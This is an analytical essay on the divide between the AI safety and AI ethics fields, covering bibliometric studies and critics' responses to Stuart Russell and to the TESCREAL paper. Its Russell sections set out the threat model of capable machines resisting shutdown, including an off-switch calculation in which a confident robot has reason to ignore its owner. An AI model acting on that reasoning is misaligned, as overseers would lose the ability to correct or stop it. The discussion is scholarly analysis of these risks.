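The subjects of the confrontational papers also suggest that the 26 ethics papers include a good deal of substantive criticism. About a third dealt with value alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, and some questioned whether a single target could represent values on which people disagree. Fourteen of the 32 (44 percent) discussed how to frame catastrophic risk, almost the same share as among critical bridging papers. Papers in the two modes seem to have argued about much the same things.

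The count could also miss hostility. The model gave high engagement scores only to papers in which the other field was a major theme, so a fairness paper that dismissed AI safety as a cult in one sentence of its introduction would score low and count as disengaged. The number of hostile ethics papers could therefore be lower or higher than 26.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the other field, but a low score doesn't reveal whether anybody refused. Three-quarters of ethics papers never mention AI safety, and many of them were presumably just about something else, such as privacy in hospital records. The 95.4 percent figure includes both this ordinary specialisation and real avoidance, and we can't tell from it how much there is of either.

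### How reliable was the model's judgment?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 chosen at random from the disengaged papers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

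A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The first comparison gave mediocre kappas of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when they found the reasons convincing. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62, and 163 papers remained in the rare modes.

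The final agreement figures are respectable, but the human judges had seen the model's reasoning by then, so their judgments were not independent of it. Some revisions were surely improvements, since a second look often catches a passage missed the first time, but an explanation can also persuade someone of a wrong answer. The earlier figures better indicate how often a fresh reader would agree with the model. The lower of them is for integration, the scale that separates confrontation from bridging.

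The authors checked disengaged papers less thoroughly, scoring only 100 of the roughly 3,370 that the model put in that group. Even if they had found no confrontational papers among the 100, the true rate could still have been as high as 3 percent, or about 100 overlooked papers, three times as many as the model found. The real number is probably much smaller, but because confrontational papers are so rare, a low error rate in a large group can change the count more than a high error rate in a small one.

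The choice of sources matters at least as much. All the ethics papers had passed review at AIES or FAccT, where reviewers can ask an author to remove an insult. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh blame "hasty blog posts" and shallow exchanges on social media for hardening the divide, but their sample contains no blog posts, social media or newspaper essays. It therefore leaves out Crawford's essay in the New York Times and Gebru's comments to MIT Technology Review. It also leaves out *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), in which Gebru and Torres trace the ideas behind artificial general intelligence to eugenics, because that paper appeared in the journal First Monday. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nevertheless cite it as an example of confrontation.

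The study also did not examine private funding, lobbying or geopolitical interests, though it notes that these "may be the primary drivers of radical confrontation". Its safety sample includes papers from CHAI, MIRI, the Center for AI Safety and Bostrom's Oxford institute, so one could examine how researchers at each of these places wrote about ethics. However, the study did not record whom the ethics papers criticised.

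### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller instead measured who writes papers together. In their data, 83.1 percent of co-author links stayed within one field, and they also examined how the two fields connect. Two researchers who have never worked together may be linked by a chain of co-authors, and the shortest such chain is called the shortest path between them. They found that the best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, and concluded that contact between the fields depends on a small number of people.

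When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the same authors, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the paths. The difference from the real network was statistically significant, but most of the concentration comes from a few people writing with a great many others. The connection was also fragile in both networks, since removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top group's share to zero in each.

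The better evidence of separation is the share of researcher pairs connected by a chain of at most five links. Such chains connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with the 21.5 percent expected if the field labels were shuffled. They connected 23.6 percent of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly easier to connect to safety researchers than to each other, so the ethics field is itself loosely connected.

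These co-authorship patterns do not measure attitudes. People choose co-authors mostly from their own laboratory, their former students and others who use the same methods. Someone who studies court software with interviews has little reason to write with someone who studies reward hacking in simulations, even if they admire each other's work. Co-authors can also disagree strongly about extinction risk and still write a good paper about testing. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social and institutional separation and could not detect other forms of intellectual exchange. They suggest that the distraction and scoping arguments underlie the separation, but their data cannot show whether the arguments caused it or people who were already separated found them convincing.

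Their keyword sorting could count an attack as cooperation. The safety list includes "existential risk" and "AI safety", and the ethics list includes "racism" and "power dynamics". A paper that accused AI safety of ignoring racism might use words from both lists and be classed as mixed, which would make its author look like a link between the fields.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 about research that collects data directly from people, for example through interviews or experiments. Technical researchers valued such work less and collaborated across disciplines less often. Participants complained most about shortages of time, money and people to study, and many also described tension with their mentors or institutions. These factors could explain some of the distance between the two fields without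 any hostility.

A survey is the most direct way to learn what researchers think of each other, but this one asked about methods and obstacles. It recruited mainly through the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists to bring the fields together, so its participants were probably friendlier to the other side than most researchers. If it had asked them about hostility, the answers would likely have understated it.

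### What 26 papers could show

Suppose each of the 26 confrontational ethics papers had exactly one target, and that 10 attacked university researchers and 16 attacked nonprofits. This split is invented, and real papers often criticise a whole field or several people at once. Nonprofits would have received 60 percent more criticism, which looks like what one would expect if academic standing protected people.

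The split would be weak evidence. If critics were equally likely to choose either kind of target, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.33). This figure comes from an exact two-sided binomial test, which treats each paper as a coin toss. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they rule out chance. A split of 8 to 18 would still miss that threshold, with a p-value of about 0.08, and the split would have to be 7 to 19 or more uneven to reach it.

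Small samples can also miss a real difference. If critics truly attacked nonprofits twice as often as university researchers, a test on 26 papers would detect it at the 0.05 level only about one time in three. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require a little over 70 papers. Even that assumes the papers are independent, which they would not be if the same few critics had written many of them.

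The even split is a debatable starting point because it assumes that critics had as many reasons and opportunities to criticise professors as nonprofits. If 60 percent of prominent safety researchers worked at nonprofits, 16 papers out of 26 would be almost exactly their share. If 60 percent were professors, the same 10 to 16 split would have a p-value below 0.05, and it would look as though critics had criticised professors less than their share of the field would predict.

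Neither Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh nor Roytburg and Miller sorted the targets of criticism by employer or funder, so the real split is unknown.

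## How ethics critics received Stuart Russell and the Berkeley centre

Without a count of the critics' targets, the best evidence is what they wrote about particular people. Russell is a good first case because few computer scientists have higher academic standing. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Stuart Russell* describes him as a Fellow of the Royal Society and a member of the US National Academy of Engineering. In October 2019 he published *Human Compatible*, a book for general readers that gave critics a full statement of his views.

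### Machines that are unsure what people want

Russell's worry begins with what he calls the gorilla problem, which Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans. Humans are weaker than gorillas and mostly wish them no harm, but gorillas now survive only where humans let them, because humans are better at getting what they want. Russell fears that people who build machines more capable than themselves will end up in the gorillas' position.

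Russell blames what he calls the standard model of building AI, in which designers give a machine an objective and the machine looks for the most effective way to achieve it. A mistake in the objective does little damage while the machine is weak, because people notice and fix it. A much more capable machine, even one that was neither malicious nor conscious, would pursue the mistaken objective more effectively and would have a reason to resist correction, since it cannot achieve its objective once somebody has switched it off.

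Russell sets out the three principles of his alternative in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Because the machine would respond to human values "whatever they are", Russell thinks designers would not have to write them down correctly in advance, which they would probably fail to do.

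The principle about behaviour draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell pioneered in 1998. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the program learns behaviour that earns it. In the inverse version, the program observes behaviour and infers the reward that would explain it. For example, someone who drives past a cheap restaurant to reach an expensive one probably cares more about the food than the price. A single trip is weak evidence, since a friend may be waiting at the expensive one, so the program considers several explanations and adjusts their probabilities as it observes more behaviour.

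The machine's uncertainty about what its owner wants is supposed to keep it under control, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a household robot could throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would value this at +10 and a 40 percent chance of −10. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the robot announces its plan and leaves the owner free to switch it off, the owner will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. In general, if U is the plan's value to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better choice between acting and doing nothing.

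The result depends on the owner's judgment and on how unsure the robot is. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, which is better than acting immediately as long as q is below 0.4. If the robot is 99 percent confident that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10q, so the robot should wait only if the owner errs less than once in a hundred times. A very confident robot with a careless owner would therefore have a reason to ignore the owner, even though its confidence could be misplaced. Russell and his Berkeley colleagues have studied such cases under the name "off-switch game".

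### Leslie's review in *Nature*

David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute in London, reviewed *Human Compatible* in *Nature* the month it came out. Book Marks, a website that collects extracts from reviews, quotes both praise and criticism from his review. Leslie called the book "a major stride in AI studies", notably for its emphasis on ethics, and thought Russell's discussion of the misuses of AI was incisive. The harsher passages have also circulated online without the praise, which could easily make the review seem hostile.

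Leslie also complained that Russell neglected the benefits AI was already bringing, for example in detecting disease, responding to disasters and tackling climate change. This is a fair comment on the book's balance, but it does not affect whether people could control a more capable machine.

Leslie's main objection was to Russell's account of intelligence, which he called "dizzyingly inconsistent". Russell defines intelligence as instrumental rationality, meaning skill at choosing actions that achieve one's objectives, whatever those are. According to Leslie, Russell then all but admits that intelligence involves more than this skill, and so hedges. The inconsistency would matter because Russell warns of a "second intelligent species". If intelligence is only skill at achieving objectives, a chess program has some of it, and improving the program doesn't bring a new species closer. If it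 includes everything people can understand, Russell needs to explain how machines built to achieve objectives would acquire the rest.

Leslie was right that the phrase "second intelligent species" suggests more than the definition supports, but Russell's argument about control does not depend on the phrase. A machine without the full range of human understanding could still be dangerous if it predicted the results of its actions better than people did, across enough of the world to evade their control. Leslie's objection weakens the claim that machines will achieve such breadth more than the claim that it would be dangerous.

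Leslie also found Russell's examples of disaster absurd. They include a domestic robot that cooks the family cat to feed a hungry child, a medical system that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer quickly, and a geoengineering system that suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic. Leslie saw no intelligence in any of these systems. He seems to have thought that a machine able to do such things would also understand that nobody wanted them done.

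Leslie added that Russell was repeating more than sixty years of AI's failures and unanswered criticisms. That history was a good reason to distrust confident predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, but Russell's warning concerns what would happen if it did. The argument has also weakened since 2019, because AI systems are now much more general than those Leslie had seen.

The review came closest to hostility at its end. Leslie wrote that Russell had fallen for the "techno-solutionist" idea that intelligence is an engineering problem, and that the real control problem was reining in "triumphalist" developers who shared Russell's mistaken definition. He did not suggest that Russell's warnings were insincere or that anyone had paid for them, and his objection would apply to anyone who defined intelligence as Russell does. The criticism is therefore substantive by the definitions used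 so far, though the language is sharp.

Russell could also have accepted part of Leslie's conclusion, since he too thinks developers are building AI on a mistaken model. But Russell's remedy is for developers to build machines on different mathematical foundations, while Leslie wants society to restrain the developers.

### Would a more intelligent machine know better?

Melanie Mitchell made a fuller version of Leslie's argument about absurd examples that autumn in a New York Times essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019). She was responding both to Russell's book and to an opinion piece he had written for the same newspaper. She began with his example of a climate system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and concludes that the solution is to reduce the human population to zero.

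Mitchell argued that Russell's climate example combines abilities that don't belong together. Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as much smarter than the best human minds in nearly every field, including "general wisdom and social skills". Russell's system is smart enough to defeat humanity, yet it lacks the common sense to see that people wanted a better climate so that they could go on living in it. Mitchell saw human intelligence as strongly integrated, with emotions, desires and a sense of self that cannot easily be separated from the ability to reason. She thought a generally intelligent machine's objectives would develop together with its other qualities, through living in human society, so nobody would "insert" them, and the machine's common sense and social judgment would temper how it pursued them.

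To support this, Mitchell borrowed an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who asked in 1979 whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast and answered "perhaps not". Neurons do something like rapid calculation, but a person cannot use them to add up a grocery bill, because the thinking self has no access to that level of the brain. A thinking machine might likewise have no conscious access to its own fast circuits. Mitchell suspected that supposed human weaknesses, such as emotion and irrational bias, are part of what makes general intelligence possible, but admitted she couldn't prove it.

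The Hofstadter example is weaker than it looks. A thinking program could use a calculator, as people do, so it wouldn't need access to its own circuits to combine human-like judgment with a computer's speed. The example works better as a warning against assuming that general intelligence automatically brings every advantage of computers.

Mitchell's claim about goals is the more important one, and it fails if understanding what people want is different from caring about it. A skilled fraudster understands his victims' wishes well and uses that understanding to rob them. A machine could likewise model human values accurately and have an objective that gives them no weight. Mitchell could answer that the fraudster is unusual, and that most people who grow up in a society absorb enough of its values to live with others. But people also share an evolved nature, while a machine would share only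 what its training produced. Her argument shows that some of Russell's examples are poorly chosen, but not that capable machines will have decent aims.

Mitchell and Russell are closer than the essay suggests. Russell also thinks it is a mistake to give machines a fixed objective, which is why he wants them to learn what people value. Mitchell expects machines to acquire suitable objectives as they become intelligent, whereas Russell thinks designers have to make sure they do. She also wrote that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries", a forecast that is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2019.

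Mitchell nicknamed Russell, Bostrom and like-minded writers the "superintelligentsia" and concluded that their speculations could not serve as a basis for AI policy. The nickname is teasing, but she did not question anyone's motives. She presented Russell as extending Bostrom's argument, applied the same objections to both, and was no gentler with one than the other. Her essay therefore allows a small direct comparison of how she treated a tenured computer scientist and the director of an institute with effective-altruist funding. The comparison is limited because Bostrom was also at a university, and because Mitchell, whose main subject is the nature of intelligence, is not an AI ethics critic in the sense used for Crawford or Gebru.

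### Respect for Russell, doubts about his priorities

Kanta Dihal was closer to the ethics field. She led a project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on the stories people tell about AI. The centre's funder, the Leverhulme Trust, also supported Russell. Dihal (2020) reviewed *Human Compatible* for Physics Today in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* and liked much of it. She called Russell one of the foremost academics in AI since the late 1980s, credited his textbook with educating generations of researchers, and praised his clear explanations and humour.

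She thought the book more practical and down-to-earth than its predecessors. She wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had raised eyebrows with its passages on selecting and modifying embryos, and that Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* dwelt on ways superintelligence might be horrible. She probably preferred Russell's book because of its content and his expertise in AI. She can't have preferred it because he was a university researcher, since Bostrom and Tegmark were also professors, at Oxford and MIT.

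Her main objection was the distraction argument, that too many people were writing about superintelligence "rather than more pressing issues such as algorithmic injustice". She wished Russell had asked whether superintelligence deserved so much attention when existing AI already threatened the climate, people's safety and their privacy. She thought today's children were more likely to end up rubbing sticks together for fire after a climate catastrophe or a world war than to see superintelligence, but she gave no figures for either probability. Even if she was right, the more likely danger doesn't automatically deserve all the attention, because it also matters how much good an extra researcher could do.

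Russell had anticipated part of this, writing that too much attention to superintelligence could leave other AI dangers understudied and underfunded. He also quoted Scott Alexander, the author of the blog Slate Star Codex, who had said that "a couple of bright people" should start on the problem. Dihal agreed that a few should, but stressed "a few". Alexander's blog was popular among effective altruists, so the quotation visibly linked Russell to that movement, but Dihal did not comment on the link.

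Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) appeared two days before Dihal's. Alexander opened with Russell's credentials, including his Berkeley chair, his advisory work for DARPA and his textbook. He valued the book partly as "proof that top scientists now think AI safety is worth writing books about". Founders Pledge had hoped CHAI would bring this legitimacy. Dihal's review suggests that Russell's reputation won him respectful attention from a sceptic but did not persuade her that more people should work on his problem.

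### A critique from inside the centre

The most detailed published objection to Russell's three principles is *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021). Thomas Krendl Gilbert worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the paper lists as his address and acknowledges as a source of his funding. Roel Dobbe was at Delft University of Technology and Yonatan Mintz at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The three thanked both safety researchers and critics of the technology industry for comments.

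Dobbe and colleagues started from an old puzzle about vagueness. If someone removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time, at what point does it stop being a heap? Epistemicists think an exact answer exists and people don't know it. Other philosophers think the world contains no such boundary, and a third group thinks a community settles the matter by how it uses the word. Dobbe and colleagues argued that researchers have taken these same positions on words such as "safe" and "fair", usually without noticing.

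Dobbe and colleagues classed Russell's approach as epistemicist, because a machine that is uncertain about human preferences and learns them from behaviour treats those preferences as facts that already exist. They quoted Russell's three principles in full and judged the vision "inadequate" where human behaviour is hard to observe. Sometimes people give too few signals to learn from, and sometimes observing them is objectionable because it requires surveillance or allows the machine to manipulate what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on detailed records of behaviour, so a machine built to respect people's wishes might invade their privacy to learn them.

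Russell has a partial answer to the privacy objection. If people mind being watched, that is one of their preferences, and a machine that learned this should watch them less. But the machine has to observe something before it can learn this, and someone has to decide how much it may observe until then.

The deeper disagreement is over whether the machine faces uncertainty or what Dobbe and colleagues call normative indeterminacy, a lack of any agreed standard for it to learn. An earlier version of the paper, also called *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019), gives an example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photos. The software wrongly matched some members, 40 percent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU called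 it unsafe for police use. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the software to accept less certain matches than Amazon recommended for such a task.

More data about either side's preferences would not settle this dispute. Amazon judged safety by whether the software worked as its customers' agreements specified, while the ACLU judged it by what could happen to anyone whose face the police scanned. A machine that observed both would learn that they disagreed, but to satisfy human preferences, as Russell's first principle requires, it would still need a rule for weighing one group's preferences against another's. Choosing that rule is a moral and political decision. Russell can make the machine uncertain about the rule too, but it can't learn which rule is right by watching people follow different ones.

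Dobbe and colleagues wanted developers to give affected people ways to object throughout a project. Those people should have a say in what a system is for, what information it uses and how its makers test it. Once it is running, they should be able to stop using it or press for changes. If no agreement emerges, developers should be able to decide not to build it. These proposals are sensible for software that police forces or welfare offices use, where people can discuss a product and withdraw it. They help less with a system already too capable for people to correct, which is the case Russell worries about most.

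Russell's critics made a wider argument that also covered the ethics field. They argued that researchers who tried to reduce bias with mathematical definitions of fairness were postponing the hard questions, and that those who rejected harmful systems outright had yet to show how refusal would produce a more just society. Their sharpest remark about the safety side compared it with Mark Zuckerberg, who had speculated that a mathematical law might govern whom people care about. They also cited William MacAskill's work on choosing between moral theories, without mentioning that he helped found effective altruism.

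Gilbert's position makes the paper relevant to the dispute over funders. Open Philanthropy was CHAI's main funder, so it probably helped to pay for a published criticism of the view on which it had based its support. The paper shows that at least one researcher at CHAI could publicly call its founder's approach inadequate while acknowledging the centre's support. It cannot refute Cremer and Kemp's account of self-censorship, because it is only one paper, and a philosophical one that criticised no donor.

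### When the off switch fails

Dobbe also wrote a critique of safety research with Deborah Raji, but it doesn't mention Russell or his centre. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) began as a workshop paper around 2020, when Raji and Dobbe were both at the AI Now Institute in New York. They compared three of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real accidents and failures.

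Two of the cases bear directly on Russell's off switch. In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida, killing the driver, after its software failed to tell the truck's white side from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time. US crash investigators named overreliance on automation among the causes, partly because the car did not check effectively that he was paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' conduct on their drives but rarely did, and the investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture".

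Both systems had human oversight, which failed because people weren't paying attention. In the earlier calculation, the robot gained by waiting only because its owner was likely to make the right decision. A distracted driver would have a high q. Russell can include this in his equations, but lowering q means changing company habits, working hours and the design of warnings, and his three principles don't cover how to do that.

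Raji and Dobbe also doubted that safety researchers had adequately described harmful side effects. *Concrete Problems* defined an accident as an unexpected harm from a system whose designer had a particular goal in mind. But companies sometimes know about a harm and accept it because other people will bear it. Netflix released customers' viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and a customer sued over the loss of privacy. Other harms occur before a system makes any decision, when firms pay people poorly to label disturbing images or use millions of faces to train recognition software.

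Raji and Dobbe's third case is less convincing. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a version of IBM's Watson meant to advise on cancer treatment. Privacy laws kept patient records from the developers, so Watson relied on guidelines and journal articles. Raji and Dobbe wrote that the programme shut down because Watson could not adapt in 2018, when a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers on evidence from very few patients. But their source for the shutdown dates from 2017. Their general warning that a substitute for real patient data can mislead is still sound, and safety researchers had already made it.

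None of these systems tried to stop people from switching it off, so the cases cannot test Russell's prediction that a more capable machine would. They do show that a purely technical account of safety is incomplete for cars and hospitals. Raji and Dobbe concluded that researchers should study engineering practice, check their theories against real cases and consult the people a system affects. A safety researcher could accept all of this and still worry about losing control of advanced AI.

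### The Reith Lectures and autonomous weapons

In 2021 Russell became the first computer scientist to give the BBC's Reith Lectures, a prestigious annual series. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) announced four lectures that would cover jobs, military conflict and human behaviour, and would warn that people were gradually losing control over AI. These topics overlapped with those of AI ethics, and the audience was far larger than an academic paper's, so one might have expected ethics critics to respond.

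A brief search found no response from an AI ethics critic to Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures, though others published reactions. In the conference paper *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, Keith Scott of De Montfort University examined the lecture on warfare, treated Russell as "effectively a public philosopher" and asked what the armed forces could usefully take from his position. The World Socialist Movement summarised the series in *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*. In its account of the first lecture, Russell mentioned that some people call corporations "profit-maximising algorithms" and thought it silly to blame them, because "we're the ones who wrote the rules". Researchers who study corporate power in AI would probably dispute that, since large companies help to write the rules. If none did so in print, they may have agreed with the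 rest of the lectures or not heard them.

Ethics researchers and Russell agree most easily about autonomous weapons. He has campaigned for years against weapons that choose and attack human targets without supervision. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* also opposes them, while stressing that they are not self-aware "Terminator" robots plotting to take over. One can therefore support Russell on weapons and reject his fears about superintelligence. His views on weapons don't depend on the argument that Leslie and Mitchell attacked, because a drone that picks its own targets can be dangerous without general intelligence. It is unclear how many AI ethics critics have endorsed his campaign by name.

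### Russell in *The AI Con*

In 2025 the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute DAIR, published *The AI Con*, a book on exaggerated claims about AI. It opens with a forum that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held in Washington in late 2023. Bender and Hanna list Russell, "an influential professor of computer science", among the notable guests, along with Yoshua Bengio and staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

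Schumer opened by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", or how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. Bender and Hanna dismissed such estimates as "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They pointed instead to people AI had already harmed, such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a thief. They did not report what number Russell gave, if any.

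The attack on p(doom) is partly right. There is no record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so the estimates are personal judgments, and their spread from 0 to 90 percent shows how little the experts agreed. But people also have to judge the chances of other events that have never happened, and an estimate can be uncertain without being fantasy. The face recognition cases show that AI harms people now, but they don't rule out worse harm later.

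Bender and Hanna also wrote that talk of doom gives an "inflated sense of self-importance to those in the room" and suggested that powerful people like to imagine themselves as heroes saving humanity. This is hostile because it accuses people of vanity, though it was aimed at lawmakers, investors and technology executives more than at Russell. Eye, a design magazine, quoted a later passage about people "ostensibly concerned with the future of humanity" who build ever-larger, energy-hungry models when they should be working to cut carbon emissions. "Ostensibly" casts doubt on their sincerity, but the charge fits AI companies better than a professor who has argued against the way those companies build AI.

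Among the critics who discussed Russell, hardly any brought up his money or his connections:

| Text | His university post | His funders or effective altruism | Type of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie's review in *Nature*, 2019 | Not in the passages on Book Marks | Not in the passages on Book Marks | Substantive, sharply worded |
| Melanie Mitchell, 2019 | Not mentioned; "the computer scientist" | Not mentioned | Substantive |
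| Dihal, 2020 | Mentioned, with praise for his career | Not mentioned, apart from the Slate Star Codex quotation | Substantive, mostly favourable |
| Dobbe and colleagues, 2021 | CHAI appears as Gilbert's workplace | CHAI appears as Gilbert's funder; cites MacAskill but not the movement | Substantive |
| Raji and Dobbe, written around 2020 | Does not name Russell | Does not name Russell | Substantive, about safety research in general |
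| Bender and Hanna, 2025 | Mentioned; "an influential professor" | Not mentioned where they name him | Substantive on p(doom), hostile toward a group that included him |

Russell's title may have discouraged personal attacks, but the type of writing is at least as good an explanation. Most of these texts are book reviews or technical papers, whose authors are expected to discuss an argument and seldom look into its funding. Most also predate the collapse of FTX in 2022, when public criticism of effective-altruist money became much more common. A fair comparison with MIRI or the Center for AI Safety would need reviews and papers about them from the same years.

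Critics may also have been harsher about Russell or CHAI in talks, podcasts and social media posts, where Bender and Hanna, for example, do much of their work. Nobody seems to have catalogued those remarks, and a thorough search for criticism of Russell by name since 2020 could change this assessment.

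## How ethics critics received the funded institutes, nonprofits and forums

Reviewers of Russell's book seldom mentioned who funded his centre. Gebru and Torres, by contrast, focused on the donors, friendships and beliefs that connect Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI and similar organisations. Their 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", argues that the drive to build advanced AI descends from eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. It is probably the best-known attack on the movements behind AI safety.

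### Seven movements under one name

Torres, a former longtermist, knew the community from the inside. At a July 2023 event, which Truthdig transcribed as *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained the acronym. While writing the paper, Gebru and Torres kept having to interrupt their argument to explain that somebody belonged to several movements at once. The main example was Bostrom, a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, helped to found longtermism and had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists. Gebru and Torres shortened the list of movements to its initials.

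Effective altruism and longtermism supply the last three letters. The other movements are:

- **Transhumanism**, which holds that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman".
- **Extropianism**, a libertarian form of transhumanism that expects intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- **Singularitarianism**, the belief that self-improving machines will soon overtake people and transform the world.
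- **Cosmism**, which in its modern form wants posthumans to spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
- **Rationalism**, the community around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to reason better and often conclude that AI matters most.

According to the paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can use standard methods to test a system made for a particular application, but they cannot properly test "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) because nobody has defined what it is for. Gebru and Torres ask why so many researchers still treat building AGI as an obvious goal, and answer that the goal grew out of Anglo-American eugenics.

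Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a detailed summary of the paper, traces the claimed descent from eugenics to AGI. Francis Galton argued in 1869 that people inherit ability and that selective marriage could produce a gifted race, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics". California forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley, soon to be president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" for the hope that humanity would transcend itself. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose enhancements that the state once tried to achieve by controlling reproduction. Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist and cosmist, co-edited the first book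 on AGI in 2007 and wanted to build a "transhuman" AGI.

The history alone would not discredit AI safety. Ronald Fisher and Karl Pearson, who developed much of modern statistics, were committed eugenicists, and ethics researchers use their methods to detect bias. Gebru and Torres therefore need to show that eugenic attitudes survived. Globaia summarises their evidence, which includes 1996 messages in which leading Extropians ranked races by intelligence. It also includes a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people are having more children, among the existential risks. Gebru and Torres also cite Cremer, who reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested scoring people partly by IQ.

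This evidence supports a serious complaint about particular people and about a community that tolerated such views. It has much less bearing on a researcher who studies reward hacking and has never heard of the Extropians. Globaia notes that many people who work on AI do not know about these ideologies, and that the paper's claim concerns those who set the goals and fund the work.

According to Globaia, the paper reports that Peter Thiel gave MIRI more than $1.6 million, that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. Gebru and Torres use these figures to argue that people who warned about AGI also helped to build it. They are right about Anthropic's early funding, but the figures do not show that the donors' warnings were insincere.

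### Which professors did the critics include?

Most of the university researchers in Globaia's lists are from Oxford. Bostrom appears under four of the seven movements. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves appear under longtermism, along with Bostrom's institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Including the Cambridge centre was somewhat unfair to Kemp, who worked there when he and Cremer criticised the same "techno-utopian" outlook.

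Globaia's summary mentions Russell only as the co-author of a standard textbook whose definition of AGI Gebru and Torres compare with three others. Its lists of organisations and grants do not include CHAI. The summary may have left out a passing reference to the centre, but Gebru and Torres evidently did not make it a main example.

The omission is notable because Open Philanthropy was CHAI's largest donor, and the paper treats that funder's grants to other organisations as evidence. Russell's academic standing might have protected him, but he also had no known history with the Extropians, and his main subject was controlling machines, not becoming posthuman. The paper also followed the companies racing to build AGI, which did not include CHAI.

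In May 2023, Gebru tweeted that Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle (People of Color in Tech, 2023). Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Citing Bostrom is weak evidence that someone accepts the bundle's seven ideologies, since anyone who discusses machine superintelligence is likely to cite his book, even if they reject it.

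Two months later, at the event Truthdig hosted, Gebru sounded more regretful. She said that Bengio had not been part of the bundle, that she had known him for a long time and that his brother had been her manager. She said Bengio had gone into "full-blown Doomer mode" after talking to Max Tegmark. She compared the belief to a secular religion and wondered whether scientists adopted it because they wanted to feel important. Her question is hostile by the definitions used here because she suggests vanity as a motive, but it is milder than Torres's description of Bostrom, at the same event, as a "neo-eugenicist".

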